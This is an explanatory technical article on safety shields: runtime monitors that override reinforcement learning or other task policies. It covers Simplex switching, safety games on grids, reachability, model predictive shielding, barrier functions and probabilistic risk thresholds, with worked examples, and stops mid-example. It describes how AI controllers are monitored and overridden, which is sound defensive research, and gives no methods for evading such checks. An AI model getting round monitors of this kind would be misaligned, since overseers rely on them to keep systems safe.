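# Safety shields and learned overrides on top of pretrained or hand-coded task policies

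## What a safety shield is and how it overrides a task policy

A safety shield is a runtime layer between a task policy and the machine or software that the policy controls. The task policy, also called the base policy, chooses actions to do the job. It may be a neural network, a hand-coded controller or an agent that runs on a language model. At each time step the policy proposes an action, and the shield either lets it through or executes a safer one. An override occurs when the shield executes an action other than the one proposed.

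Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "shield" for what robotics and control engineers call a "safety filter" and aerospace engineers call "run-time assurance". *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides the device into three parts: a monitor that checks whether the proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the task policy when the monitor flags the action.

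### One time step

The cart-pole is a standard test problem in control. A cart with a hinged pole on top runs along a short track, and the controller must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set safety limits of 0.5 metres from the centre for the cart and 45 degrees from upright for the pole. A standard learning algorithm with no shield earned an average score of 478.6 out of a maximum of 500, the highest of the eight methods they compared. It also broke the limits 74.4 times on average over five runs. The network balances the pole very well, but its score contains no term for the limits.

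One of the shields in the same study runs in a control loop that repeats 50 times a second. In each cycle, it reads the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. From these four numbers it computes a safety margin, which is 1 when everything is centred and still and falls to 0 at the edge of a region inside which a simple fallback controller provably respects both limits. Suppose the cart is near the right-hand end of the track and the pole leans right. The network outputs a command to push hard to the right to catch the pole. If the margin has dropped to 0.2 and the designer has set the threshold at 0.3, the shield replaces that command with the fallback controller's. The fallback uses a fixed formula that multiplies each of the four readings by a constant and adds up the results to set the force. The shield repeats the check every cycle and returns control to the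 network once the margin is back above the threshold.

This monitor checks only the cart's state. Others also check the proposed action, so they can allow a harmless command in a risky position. In either case, the region a designer can certify for one particular fallback is usually smaller than the safe set, which contains every state from which some sequence of actions can still avoid all violations.

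### States, actions and rewards

The four readings make up the state, which is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. An action is what the controller can do in one step, here a force on the cart. A policy is a rule that takes a state and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. The reward is a number that scores each step. In the cart-pole task, it is high when the cart and pole are close to their targets and lower when the motor works hard. The rewards of an episode add up to the return, which is the score above. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error to raise the expected return. Much of the danger comes from the trials, because a learner finds out what an action does by taking it.

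The usual mathematical model for this setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

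That list has no separate entry for safety. A designer can add a penalty for violations to the reward, but the learner then trades safety off against the other reward terms, and it must commit violations to learn how large the penalty is. A shield keeps the safety requirement separate from the reward.

### Four ways to intervene

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) uses a safety function that returns 1 if a verification procedure has proved an action safe in the current state and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. A permissive shield rejects few safe actions. The paper describes three ways to use the function (masking, replacement and projection), and later work adds blending.

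In masking, also known as pre-shielding, the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. If the policy assigns probabilities to actions, the shield sets the probabilities of unsafe actions to zero and rescales the rest. For example, if a policy gives "left", "right" and "stay" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and "left" is unsafe, then "right" rises to 0.6 and "stay" to 0.4. However, the shield must check many actions at every step. If it can confirm only one or two as safe in the time available, a learning policy has almost nothing to compare, and Krasowski and colleagues expect it to learn badly.

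Alternatively, the shield can wait for the policy to propose an action and alter it if it is unsafe, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls post-shielding. In the simplest version, the shield replaces the unsafe action with either a random safe one or the output of a fallback controller, and the replacement may be unrelated to what the policy proposed. The fallback controller is the only practical choice in fast or complicated situations where working out the whole set of safe actions takes too long.

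Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the network proposes 10 newtons and anything up to 6 is safe, the shield applies 6. It finds this action by solving a small optimisation problem in each cycle, often using a control barrier function, a formula that limits how fast the system may approach the edge of safety. The method needs a meaningful distance between actions, which a list of discrete options may not have. The solver can also fail to find a solution. Cao and colleagues found that this happened often near the safety boundary with their projection shield, which had 43.8 violations on the cart-pole, although they grant that more tuning might have improved it.

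Blending mixes the two commands:

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × fallback action

The weight λ runs from 0, where the task policy has full control, to 1, where the fallback does. If the task policy proposes 10 newtons to the right, the fallback proposes 4 newtons to the left and λ is 0.5, the cart gets 3 newtons to the right. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used this scheme in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* to supervise the pilot of a modified F-16 fighter. They set λ to e^(−βh), where h measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of its safe operating region and β sets how late the fallback comes in. Mixing two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. For example, a car that could pass an obstacle on the left or on the right will hit it by averaging the two paths. The safety guarantee comes from the edge of the region, where λ reaches 1 and the fallback acts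 alone.

Blending also complicates a common statistic, the intervention rate, or the share of steps on which the shield overrides the task policy. Under the exponential formula, λ is never exactly zero, so the shield changes nearly every command at least slightly. The average of λ therefore describes the shield's influence better than a count of overrides.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers outside machine learning have also used trusted controllers to replace less trusted ones. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents the Simplex architecture as a way to change the software of a factory or a radar while it runs. It describes a line manager who refused to install a research department's method for raising a plant's yield and quality, because the last edit to the control code had stopped the process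 and cost thousands of dollars. Voting among redundant computers does not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade one computer in three, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, those two outvote the third even when the new code has a bug.

Simplex puts a simple, trusted controller beside a complex new one, with logic that switches between them. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum (the cart-pole again) and invited the audience to rewrite the control program as it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

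Sha later explains the principle with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified routine prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, checks that its output is in order, and runs the slow program when the answer is wrong or late. In control, nobody can readily test whether a steering command is correct, so the switching logic applies a weaker test. It rejects any command that might carry the system out of the region where the simple controller can stabilise it, and accepts all others. Sha sees the same idea in the Boeing 777, whose elaborate flight software is backed by a second controller based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747.

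Only the simple controller and the switching logic need verification. The argument for this starts from recoverable states, which Yang, Islam and colleagues define in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* as states where the simple controller could take over and keep the system safe from then on. This is a stricter condition than being safe now. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a car that is 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second, which has not hit the wall yet but will in one second.

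At each check, the switching logic reads the state and the complex controller's current command, and computes every state the system could reach before the next check. If any of these is unsafe, or if the system could be in an unrecoverable state at the next check, the simple controller takes over. Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. If the complex controller stays in charge, nothing unsafe can happen before the next check, and the state will again be recoverable then, so the same reasoning applies at every later check. If the simple controller takes over, it does so from a recoverable state, from which it is safe by definition. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the complex controller chose its command, so that controller could be a neural network, a program full of bugs, or a person, as in Sha's example of a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine.

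*Human-AI Safety* (2024) loosens the requirement on the fallback further by allowing any fallback policy, even a poor one, provided that the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed from a given state. With a poor fallback, the system stays safe, but the task policy has less freedom because fewer states are recoverable and the shield must step in earlier.

The proof depends on conditions, and real systems can fail when those conditions don't hold. Yang and colleagues assume that the hardware works and that the command stays fixed between checks. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can neither corrupt the simple part nor delay it. Crenshaw points out that the early pendulum system could not have tolerated a faulty sensor, and that Simplex is useful only for jobs that can be divided into essential functions, which must always work, and optional ones.

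### Where safety knowledge enters

Safety knowledge can enter a shielded system through its specification, world model, hazard labels, fallback policy or task policy.

The specification states what must never happen, or may happen only with a stated probability. People nearly always write it by hand, and it can be as short as "the cart stays within 0.5 metres of the centre". A system can also learn preferences from human feedback, but Krasowski and colleagues consider this error-prone for safety because constraints that rarely apply are hard to convey through feedback.

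The model predicts what an action will lead to. It can be much simpler than the world, provided that it errs towards caution and includes everything that matters for safety. Singletary and colleagues treated their jet as a point mass with no wind and described it with eight numbers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which builds shields from logical specifications, holds that some approximate model of which actions are unsafe is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state. Engineers don't have to write the whole model by hand. They can supply the equations of motion and learn from data how large the disturbances get, or they can train a safety critic, a network that estimates the chance of a future violation directly from a state and an action.

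Labels connect sensor readings to the specification. A rule against collisions fails if the camera software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, even if the shield has been proven correct. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) studies a controller that steers an aircraft from camera images and sometimes takes it off the runway. It adds a detector that flags images on which the controller is likely to fail, and a fallback that slows the aircraft down. The fallback needs very little knowledge of hazards because the detector identifies them. This kind of perception is hard to program by hand, so it is usually learned from examples labelled by people or a simulator.

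Hand-written fallback policies tend to be simple maneuvers, such as braking, hovering or holding level. The one for the F-16 is a level 180-degree turn, which engineers tuned in simulation and with pilots' comments on how it felt. A system can also learn a recovery policy, but its designers then have to show that it works.

Finally, knowledge can go into the task policy, for instance when a network learns corrections on top of a safe hand-coded controller. Cao and colleagues tested such a method in their cart-pole comparison. It scored 477.6, about as well as the plain learner. With no monitor to enforce the limits at runtime, it still broke them 16.4 times on average, compared with 74.4 for the plain learner.

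### Informed agents, uninformed baselines and three measures

An informed agent has a particular piece of safety knowledge, such as a model, a rule or a trained fallback. Its uninformed baseline lacks that knowledge but should otherwise be the same as the informed agent. The terms mean little unless it is clear what that knowledge is. Cao and colleagues gave every learner the same sensor information, so that only the safety design set the informed methods apart.

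Two agents can be equal on one of three measures (task reward, violations during training, and violations once deployed) and differ widely on another. On the cart-pole, the uninformed learner had a return of 478.6 and a violation count of 74.4. The blending method that Cao and colleagues propose, which uses safety knowledge, had nearly the same return, 477.7, but no violations. The Simplex-style switching shield also had no violations, but its return was 384.5 and varied widely from run to run, so how a shield intervenes can matter as much as the knowledge behind it.

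The distinction between training and deployment matters just as much. In one simulation in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone has to avoid a second drone. The shielded learner never collides and learns much sooner, while the unshielded one collides many times before it learns to stay clear. Both end with about the same reward, so the remaining difference is the crashes during training. In a simulator, those crashes only waste time. OpenAI's *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019) observed that most training took place in simulators, but predicted that this would change because the real world is hard to simulate.

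Deployment counts should also include whether the shield stays on. A network trained with a shield but run without one is a different system from the network and shield together, so its record is not evidence of how the combined system performs.

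## Shields computed from a model with absolute guarantees

If engineers can list everything a system's environment might do, they can compute a shield in advance and prove that no task policy running under it will ever violate the specification. The model must include every possible outcome of each action but not the probabilities, because the shield guards against the worst outcome, however rare. Shields that tolerate a small risk need a model with probabilities.

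A system can be in a state that breaks no rule but makes a later failure unavoidable, like Crenshaw's car heading for the wall. Engineers have to find all such states to compute a shield.

### From a written rule to a game

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute shields for worlds with finitely many states. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank whose controller must learn to save energy. An open inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

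The designer writes this rule in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The limits on the water become G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100). With one step per second, the valve rule becomes

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

together with its mirror image for opening. In words, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

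These are safety properties in the technical sense, meaning that every run that breaks one does so at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is also a safety property, but "the drone eventually reaches its target" isn't, because a drone that hasn't arrived yet could still arrive later. A shield can keep such a goal achievable, for example by preventing the drone from draining its battery on the way, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that reaching the goal depends on further assumptions about the agent.

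Software translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that reads the run step by step and stores just enough of the past to detect a violation. The valve rule needs seven states. Six record whether the valve is open or closed and for how long (one second, two seconds, or three or more), and the seventh marks a violation.

The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of the tank. It has one state per litre of water and lists which levels can follow each level when the valve is open and when it is closed. It leaves out the heater, which is irrelevant to the rule.

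Pairing the six automaton states with the 100 water levels gives 600 combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues add one state for a broken rule and one for behaviour that the abstraction excludes, for a total of 602. They treat these as positions in a two-player game. The controller chooses the actions, and an opponent representing the environment chooses the water level from those the abstraction allows. The opponent wins if the rule is ever broken.

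The shield keeps the controller in positions from which it can always win. In the tank, the shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could raise the level by 6 litres if nothing flows out, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it allows three seconds of outflow with no inflow.

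### Working backwards on a windy grid

Software solves such a game by working backwards from the violations. Suppose a drone crosses a grid with columns A to E from west to east and rows 1 to 5 from south to north. At each step it moves one column east, and the task policy chooses whether it also moves one row north, stays in its row ("straight") or moves one row south. A gust may then push it one row south. A drone that would leave the grid at the top or bottom stays in the edge row. A building fills E2, E3 and E4, and a drone that reaches E1 or E5 has passed it safely.

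The algorithm keeps a set of losing cells, which at first contains only the building. In each round, it adds every cell where each of the three moves could lead into the set.

Round 1 adds D3 and D4. From D4, north leads to E5 in still air but to E4 in a gust. From D3, south leads to E1 in a gust but to E2 in still air. The other two moves from each hit the building either way. D2 stays out of the set because south leads to E1 with or without a gust.

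Round 2 adds C4 to the losing cells. From there, north leads to D5 or D4, straight to D4 or D3, and south to D3 or D2, so every move might end in a losing cell. The round does not add C3, because south from there leads to D2 or D1, which are both safe.

Round 3 adds nothing. Even from B4, the drone can go south to C3 or C2. The algorithm stops, with this result:

| Row | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
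| 5 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 4 | safe | safe | round 2 | round 1 | building |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | round 1 | building |
| 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The 19 safe cells form the safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. For each cell, the shield stores the moves whose possible outcomes all stay in the region. At C3, the only such move is south. If the policy proposes to fly straight from C3, the drone can't hit anything in the next step, but in still air it would arrive at D3, where only a gust at the right moment could prevent a crash. The shield therefore overrides the move two steps before any crash.

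The running time grows in proportion to the size of the game, and each feature the designer adds multiplies that size. Ten battery levels would turn the 25 cells into 250 positions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends leaving out every feature that doesn't affect safety, and reports that the best current methods handle environments with billions of states. Everyday tools are more limited. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) connect a shield generator to the standard Python libraries for reinforcement learning, but their software can only handle small state spaces because it stores every state explicitly.

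### Why one-step checks protect the whole run

At runtime the shield checks only the current cell and the proposed move. This is enough for the same reason as in the Simplex architecture. Every cell in the winning region has at least one move that keeps the drone in the region whatever the wind does, so a drone that starts inside never has to leave. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends shields to models with uncertain transition probabilities, calls a shield "realizable" if an allowed continuation always exists.

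The shield also never blocks an action that is safe according to the model, as Alshiekh and colleagues prove. It is built to block an action only when the opponent could respond with moves that the abstraction permits and force a violation. In that case, some Markov decision process agrees with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, and gives each of those moves a probability above zero. In this process, the action would create a real chance of a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. The real environment could be this process, so a shield with an absolute guarantee has to block the action.

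This result depends on the model. If the wind never blows, flying straight from B5 is harmless, but the shield still blocks it because the model allows a gust that would push the drone to C4. A shield computed from a coarse model can interfere a great deal and still satisfy the theorem.

A learner that trains under a shield can keep its convergence guarantee. The shield and the environment together form a new Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on all such processes also converges on this one, to the best policy the shield permits. Alshiekh and colleagues require that the learner see the shield's internal state as well as the environment's, unless the safety rule only limits the current state and the observation already determines the state of the abstraction. They also require that a shield that substitutes random safe actions choose them with fixed probabilities. The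 argument does not give deep networks a convergence guarantee, since they usually lack one even without a shield.

When the shield replaces an action, the learner still has to assign the action it proposed either a penalty or the reward the substitute earned. In both cases the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated domains. In one, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9 × 9 grid in a fixed order without hitting a wall. Computing the shield took less than 2 seconds. The learner gave the shield a ranked list of three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. Over 100 episodes, only the unshielded learners received negative rewards, even when the penalty for a crash was large, and the shielded learner tended to improve faster.

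In a 15 × 9 grid with a moving obstacle, the shield's details mattered more. Four shielded versions differed in whether the learner submitted one action or three and whether it was penalized for overridden actions. Only the version with three actions and no penalty found the best route.

In the third test, a car had to circle a block on a 480 × 480 pixel map. It moved 3 pixels per step, could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, and had eight sensors that detected walls within 60 pixels. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing after about 150 episodes. Another test used an 18 × 5 Pac-Man maze with one ghost, and its shield took under 7 seconds to compute. The shielded player cleared the maze from the first episode onwards.

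The uninformed baseline did best in the water tank experiment. Learners with and without a shield both reached an optimal policy within 1,000 episodes, but the shielded ones got there much sooner. A longer version of the paper adds the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out and must not surface needlessly before rescuing any divers. The shield enforced both rules and left the score unchanged.

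These results show that the method works, but they are weak evidence of how much a shield helps in general. The paper plots rewards but does not report violation counts. In both grids, the shield had an exact model of the world, while the baseline had to discover every hazard by hitting it. In Seaquest, the learner saw only the screen, while the shield got its inputs from the simulator.

Pranger and Könighofer report a case in which the unshielded learner never caught up with the shielded one. An agent had to reach a goal in a grid patrolled by an adversary, and the shield was computed on the assumption that the adversary would always make the worst possible move for the agent. Averaged over five runs, the shielded learner soon reached the goal and kept avoiding capture. The unshielded learner lost one point for each capture and gained one for reaching the goal, but it never learned an effective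 way to avoid the adversary, and its captures rose steadily throughout training.

### Reachability for continuous motion

A cart-pole's state consists of its position, speed, angle and rate of turn, which are all continuous. Dividing the range of each into 100 intervals gives 100 million cells. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability extends the backward computation to continuous systems. It assigns each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin the system will ever have from x if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The safe set contains the states where V(x) is at least zero. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* covers this method together with the barrier functions described below.

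A computer finds V by starting from the present margin at each point and solving a differential equation backwards in time. Like the rounds on the grid, the calculation continues until the values stop changing. The amount of computation rises exponentially with the number of state variables, so engineers use this method mainly for systems with only a few.

Some safe sets have a simple formula. A vehicle that drives towards a wall at speed v and can brake at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. The safe set contains every combination of speed and distance for which the wall is at least that far away.

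### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) checks individual states as they come up instead of computing the whole safe set. The shield simulates the proposed action for one control step, then simulates the fallback policy from the resulting state for up to N steps. If the fallback reaches a region where it can stay safe forever, with no violation on the way, the shield allows the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback's action.

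Suppose a vehicle drives at 2 m/s towards a wall 3.2 m away. It can brake at 1 m/s², its controller issues a command every 0.5 s, and the fallback is to brake to a stop. If the task policy proposes holding this speed, the vehicle covers 2 × 0.5 = 1 m during the step and then needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m to stop. The total of 3.0 m is less than 3.2 m, so the shield allows the action.

If the policy instead proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the vehicle covers 2 × 0.5 + ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 1.125 m during the step. It then travels at 2.5 m/s and needs 2.5²/(2 × 1) = 3.125 m to stop. The total of 4.25 m exceeds the distance to the wall, so the shield overrides the action and brakes. After one step of braking, the vehicle moves at 1.5 m/s and is 2.325 m from the wall. Keeping that speed for another step and then braking to a stop would take 1.875 m, so the shield returns control to the policy if it proposes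 this.

The safety proof is again the Simplex argument: whenever the shield rejects an action, the fallback that passed the previous check is still available.

Bastani builds the fallback from a recovery policy, which tries to bring the system to rest, and an equilibrium policy, which then keeps it there. For the cart-pole, the equilibrium policy is a simple linear controller that a mathematical check has shown to be safe within a certain region. The recovery policy can be a neural network with no safety proof, because the shield simulates it before relying on it.

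In Bastani's test, a cart had to move steadily to the right while its pole stayed within 0.15 radians of upright. The task and recovery policies were both small networks trained on runs of 200 steps. On new runs of that length, the task policy was perfectly safe without a shield and earned more reward than the shielded version. When only the run length changed, to 1,000 steps, nearly every state the unshielded policy visited was unsafe, while the shielded version remained 100% safe. The shielded result was measured over 100 random runs, and the proof doesn't strictly cover it, because the check on the linear controller used an approximation of the cart-pole's equations.

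Bastani also ran a shield with no recovery policy. It was equally safe, but the cart could hardly move because it had to stay where the linear controller alone could save it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) compares several methods and finds a similar loss of performance. On a basic cart-pole task, model predictive shielding achieved the full return of 200 with no violations. On a second cart-pole task, it again had no violations, but its return was only 43.2. An unshielded learner that limited violations through its training objective reached 171.0 on the second task, but its safety probability was 0.811. The paper concludes that performance depends critically on the quality of the fallback and the size of the region in which engineers have verified it.

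Researchers have tried to reduce this loss of reward by choosing better ways back to safety. Dynamic model predictive shielding searches for the recovery plan that earns the most reward, as *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) explains. On the second cart-pole task, this method raised the return to 65.1, still far below the unshielded learner's. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares shields of this family by the set of states in which they do not override the task policy, a direct measure of how permissive they are.

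### Barrier functions

Shields that use projection make only the smallest sufficient change to an action, often with the help of control barrier functions. These apply to systems with equations of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change and u is the action. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive inside a safe region and negative outside it. This h is a control barrier function if every state in the region has an available action u that satisfies

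∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the action, and γ is a positive constant. Well inside the region, h is large, so the condition allows it to fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and the condition does not allow it to fall, so the system can't leave the region.

The shield then solves a small optimisation problem at every moment:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x)

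Here u_task is the proposed action. The constraint is linear in u and the objective is quadratic, so this is a quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve fast enough for real-time control. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the approach for cars and adds the task to the same program through a second function that measures progress towards the goal. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), the condition is as weak as a safety condition can be, because under reasonable assumptions h is a control barrier function whenever any controller can keep the system inside the region.

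For the vehicle and the wall, a suitable h is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If d is the distance to the wall and the vehicle brakes at 1 m/s², then h = d − v²/2, which is currently 3.2 − 2 = 1.2 m. An acceleration u changes h at a rate of −v(1 + u). With γ = 2 per second, the condition is −2(1 + u) ≥ −2.4, so u can be at most 0.2 m/s². The shield therefore reduces the proposed acceleration from 1 to 0.2 m/s², whereas model predictive shielding would have braked. If h reaches zero, the limit becomes u ≤ −1, which is full braking.

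The designer has to account for braking in h, because the distance to the wall alone would not work. That distance shrinks at a rate of v, which the current acceleration does not affect, so the condition would contain no action for the shield to adjust. For a complicated machine, finding a valid h is the hard part.

The guarantee also assumes that the shield updates its command continuously. If the vehicle holds an acceleration of 0.2 m/s² for a full control step of 0.5 s, it covers 1.025 m and then needs 2.205 m to stop. The total of 3.23 m is 3 cm more than the available distance. A real controller therefore needs short steps or an extra margin.

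A safe system may also get stuck. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) finds that these programs can create stable resting points the designer didn't want. For example, a robot with an obstacle directly between it and its goal may stop in front of the obstacle, because standing still is the safe action closest to driving straight ahead.

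### When the assumptions fail

All these proofs require that the safe set isn't empty and that the system starts inside it. If the building on the grid filled all of column E, the backward rounds would add all the remaining cells to the unsafe set, and no shield could exist. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises designers to relax the specification in such cases if they can. Bastani assumes that the system starts in the region where the fallback is known to be safe, such as at rest. The system can also leave the safe set during operation. The software by Pranger and Könighofer then allows only the actions with the lowest computed risk, which is sensible but no longer guarantees safety.

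Safety games and model predictive shielding need computing time at different stages. Most of the computation for a safety game happens before deployment, so if the model is too large to solve, there is no shield. Model predictive shielding has to finish its simulation within each control step. If it runs out of time, the shield can treat the proposed action as unsafe and use the fallback that the previous check approved, so a slow computer makes the system more cautious but not less safe.

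Sensing errors are more dangerous, because the shield does the correct calculation for the wrong state. Suppose the vehicle's sensor reads 3.2 m when the wall is 2.9 m away. The shield lets the vehicle keep its speed, but the vehicle then needs 3.0 m to stop. Finite shields have the same weakness in the function that maps observations to model states. In principle, designers can compensate by permitting only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations. But *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that policies for partially observable worlds are hard or even impossible to compute in general.

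A wrong model also removes the guarantee. On the grid, a gust that pushed the drone two rows south instead of one could move it from the safe cell D5 into E4. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour that the model excludes as a win for the controller, because they guarantee safety only when the environment matches the model. After such an event, their shield allows every action.

Designers can protect against modest errors in the model by assuming worse conditions than they expect, but this makes the shield less permissive. If the designer of the vehicle's shield assumes only 0.8 m/s² of braking, keeping the speed requires 3.5 m, and the shield overrides an action that would have been safe with the full braking force. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory of barrier functions to systems whose true equations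 differ somewhat from the model's.

People are especially hard to model, but a shield that treats another driver as an adversary has to keep the car so far away that it can barely drive. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021), Inala, Ma and colleagues instead assume that a driver who might otherwise crash will at least brake gently, while steering up to 18 degrees in either direction. Their shield checks that the robot car can stop safely whatever combination of these responses occurs. They placed it over an aggressive controller that ignored other cars, and simulated merging, crossing an intersection and turning left across traffic.

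With simulated drivers, the shielded car was safe in all 100 runs. It was also much faster than a hand-made planner that was designed to avoid collisions but still had some. Inala and colleagues then asked 18 people to drive the other car by keyboard, putting safety first but trying to reach their goal before the robot. The shielded car was still faster than the planner, but it had somewhat more unsafe runs. The researchers had set the shield's parameters as aggressively as the simulated drivers allowed, and they expect that more cautious settings, tuned to data from real drivers, would restore safety.

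## Shields that allow a small risk

A shield with an absolute guarantee would block every action in many real systems. Sensors and motors occasionally fail, and if the model allows for failure at every step, no action is guaranteed to be safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the designer give each failure a probability and require only that the chance of a violation stay low.

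The designer also has to choose a time horizon. An event with a tiny probability at each step will almost certainly happen eventually if the system runs forever, so a limit on risk over unlimited time would be nearly as strict as absolute safety. The horizon can be the length of the mission, the life of the battery or the time an emergency procedure takes.

### The least achievable risk

The shield needs to know the smallest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy could achieve from each state. Write p_k(s) for this probability when k steps remain. It is 1 if s is a bad state. For any other state, p_0(s) is 0, and for k ≥ 1

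p_k(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_{k−1}(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The sum is the risk of taking a now and then acting as safely as possible. Software computes p_0, then p_1 and so on, in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps.

Suppose a gust strikes the drone's windy grid with probability 0.1 at each step. Column D is one step from the building. From D4, the safest move is north, which crashes only in a gust, so p_1(D4) = 0.1. From D3, the safest move is south, which crashes unless there is a gust, so p_1(D3) = 0.9. The other cells in column D have a risk of 0.

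Column C is two steps away. From C4, the three moves have these risks:

- north: 0.9 × p_1(D5) + 0.1 × p_1(D4) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- straight: 0.9 × p_1(D4) + 0.1 × p_1(D3) = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18
- south: 0.9 × p_1(D3) + 0.1 × p_1(D2) = 0.81 + 0 = 0.81

The minimum is p_2(C4) = 0.01. Flying straight from B5, one column back, leads to C4 only in a gust, so its risk is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

A shield that allows any action with a risk of up to 0.02 permits the straight move from B5, which the absolute shield blocks, and the move north from C4. If gusts strike both times, the drone ends up in D4, where even the best move has a risk of 0.1, so the shield blocks every action and needs a second rule. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows only actions whose risk is within a fixed margin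 of the safest action's risk.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulation in which a drone had to deliver a package among buildings while the wind displaced it with a probability of 5% per step. The shields used a horizon of 20 steps and risk thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations. With a threshold of 0, the drone learned to fly around a building, which reduced its reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than the unshielded learner did. These two versions learned faster and received more reward than both the unshielded learner and the zero-risk version. However, as in the earlier grid experiments, only the shielded learners had a model.

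### Small risks add up

A threshold on each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a task in which the probability of failure over four steps must not exceed 0.1. Suppose, for illustration, that action A never fails and action B fails with probability 0.08. Before each step, the shield computes the risk of taking B once and only A after that. This risk is always 0.08, so the shield always allows B. A policy that chooses B at all four steps fails with probability 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 0.28.

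The shield could remember the first B and block the next one. The article avoids this because such a shield restricts the policy for risks it has already survived, and tends to be conservative and hard to compute. That choice may be sensible for a machine in service, but it gives up the limit of 0.1 on the whole run.

Another common design blocks an action if the ratio of its risk to the lowest achievable risk is too high. This design provides no overall guarantee either. It also becomes useless when some action has no risk, because the ratio is then infinite for every action with any risk, and the shield blocks as much as an absolute one.

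### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

An absolute shield makes every task policy safe and never alters one that was already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can guarantee both properties when the specification allows some risk.

Their example is a fork. The system goes left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the policy has no influence on this. On either side, it then chooses between a safe action, which ends the run well, and a risky action, which always leads to the bad state. The specification allows the bad state with a probability of at most 0.5. There are four policies that choose without randomising:

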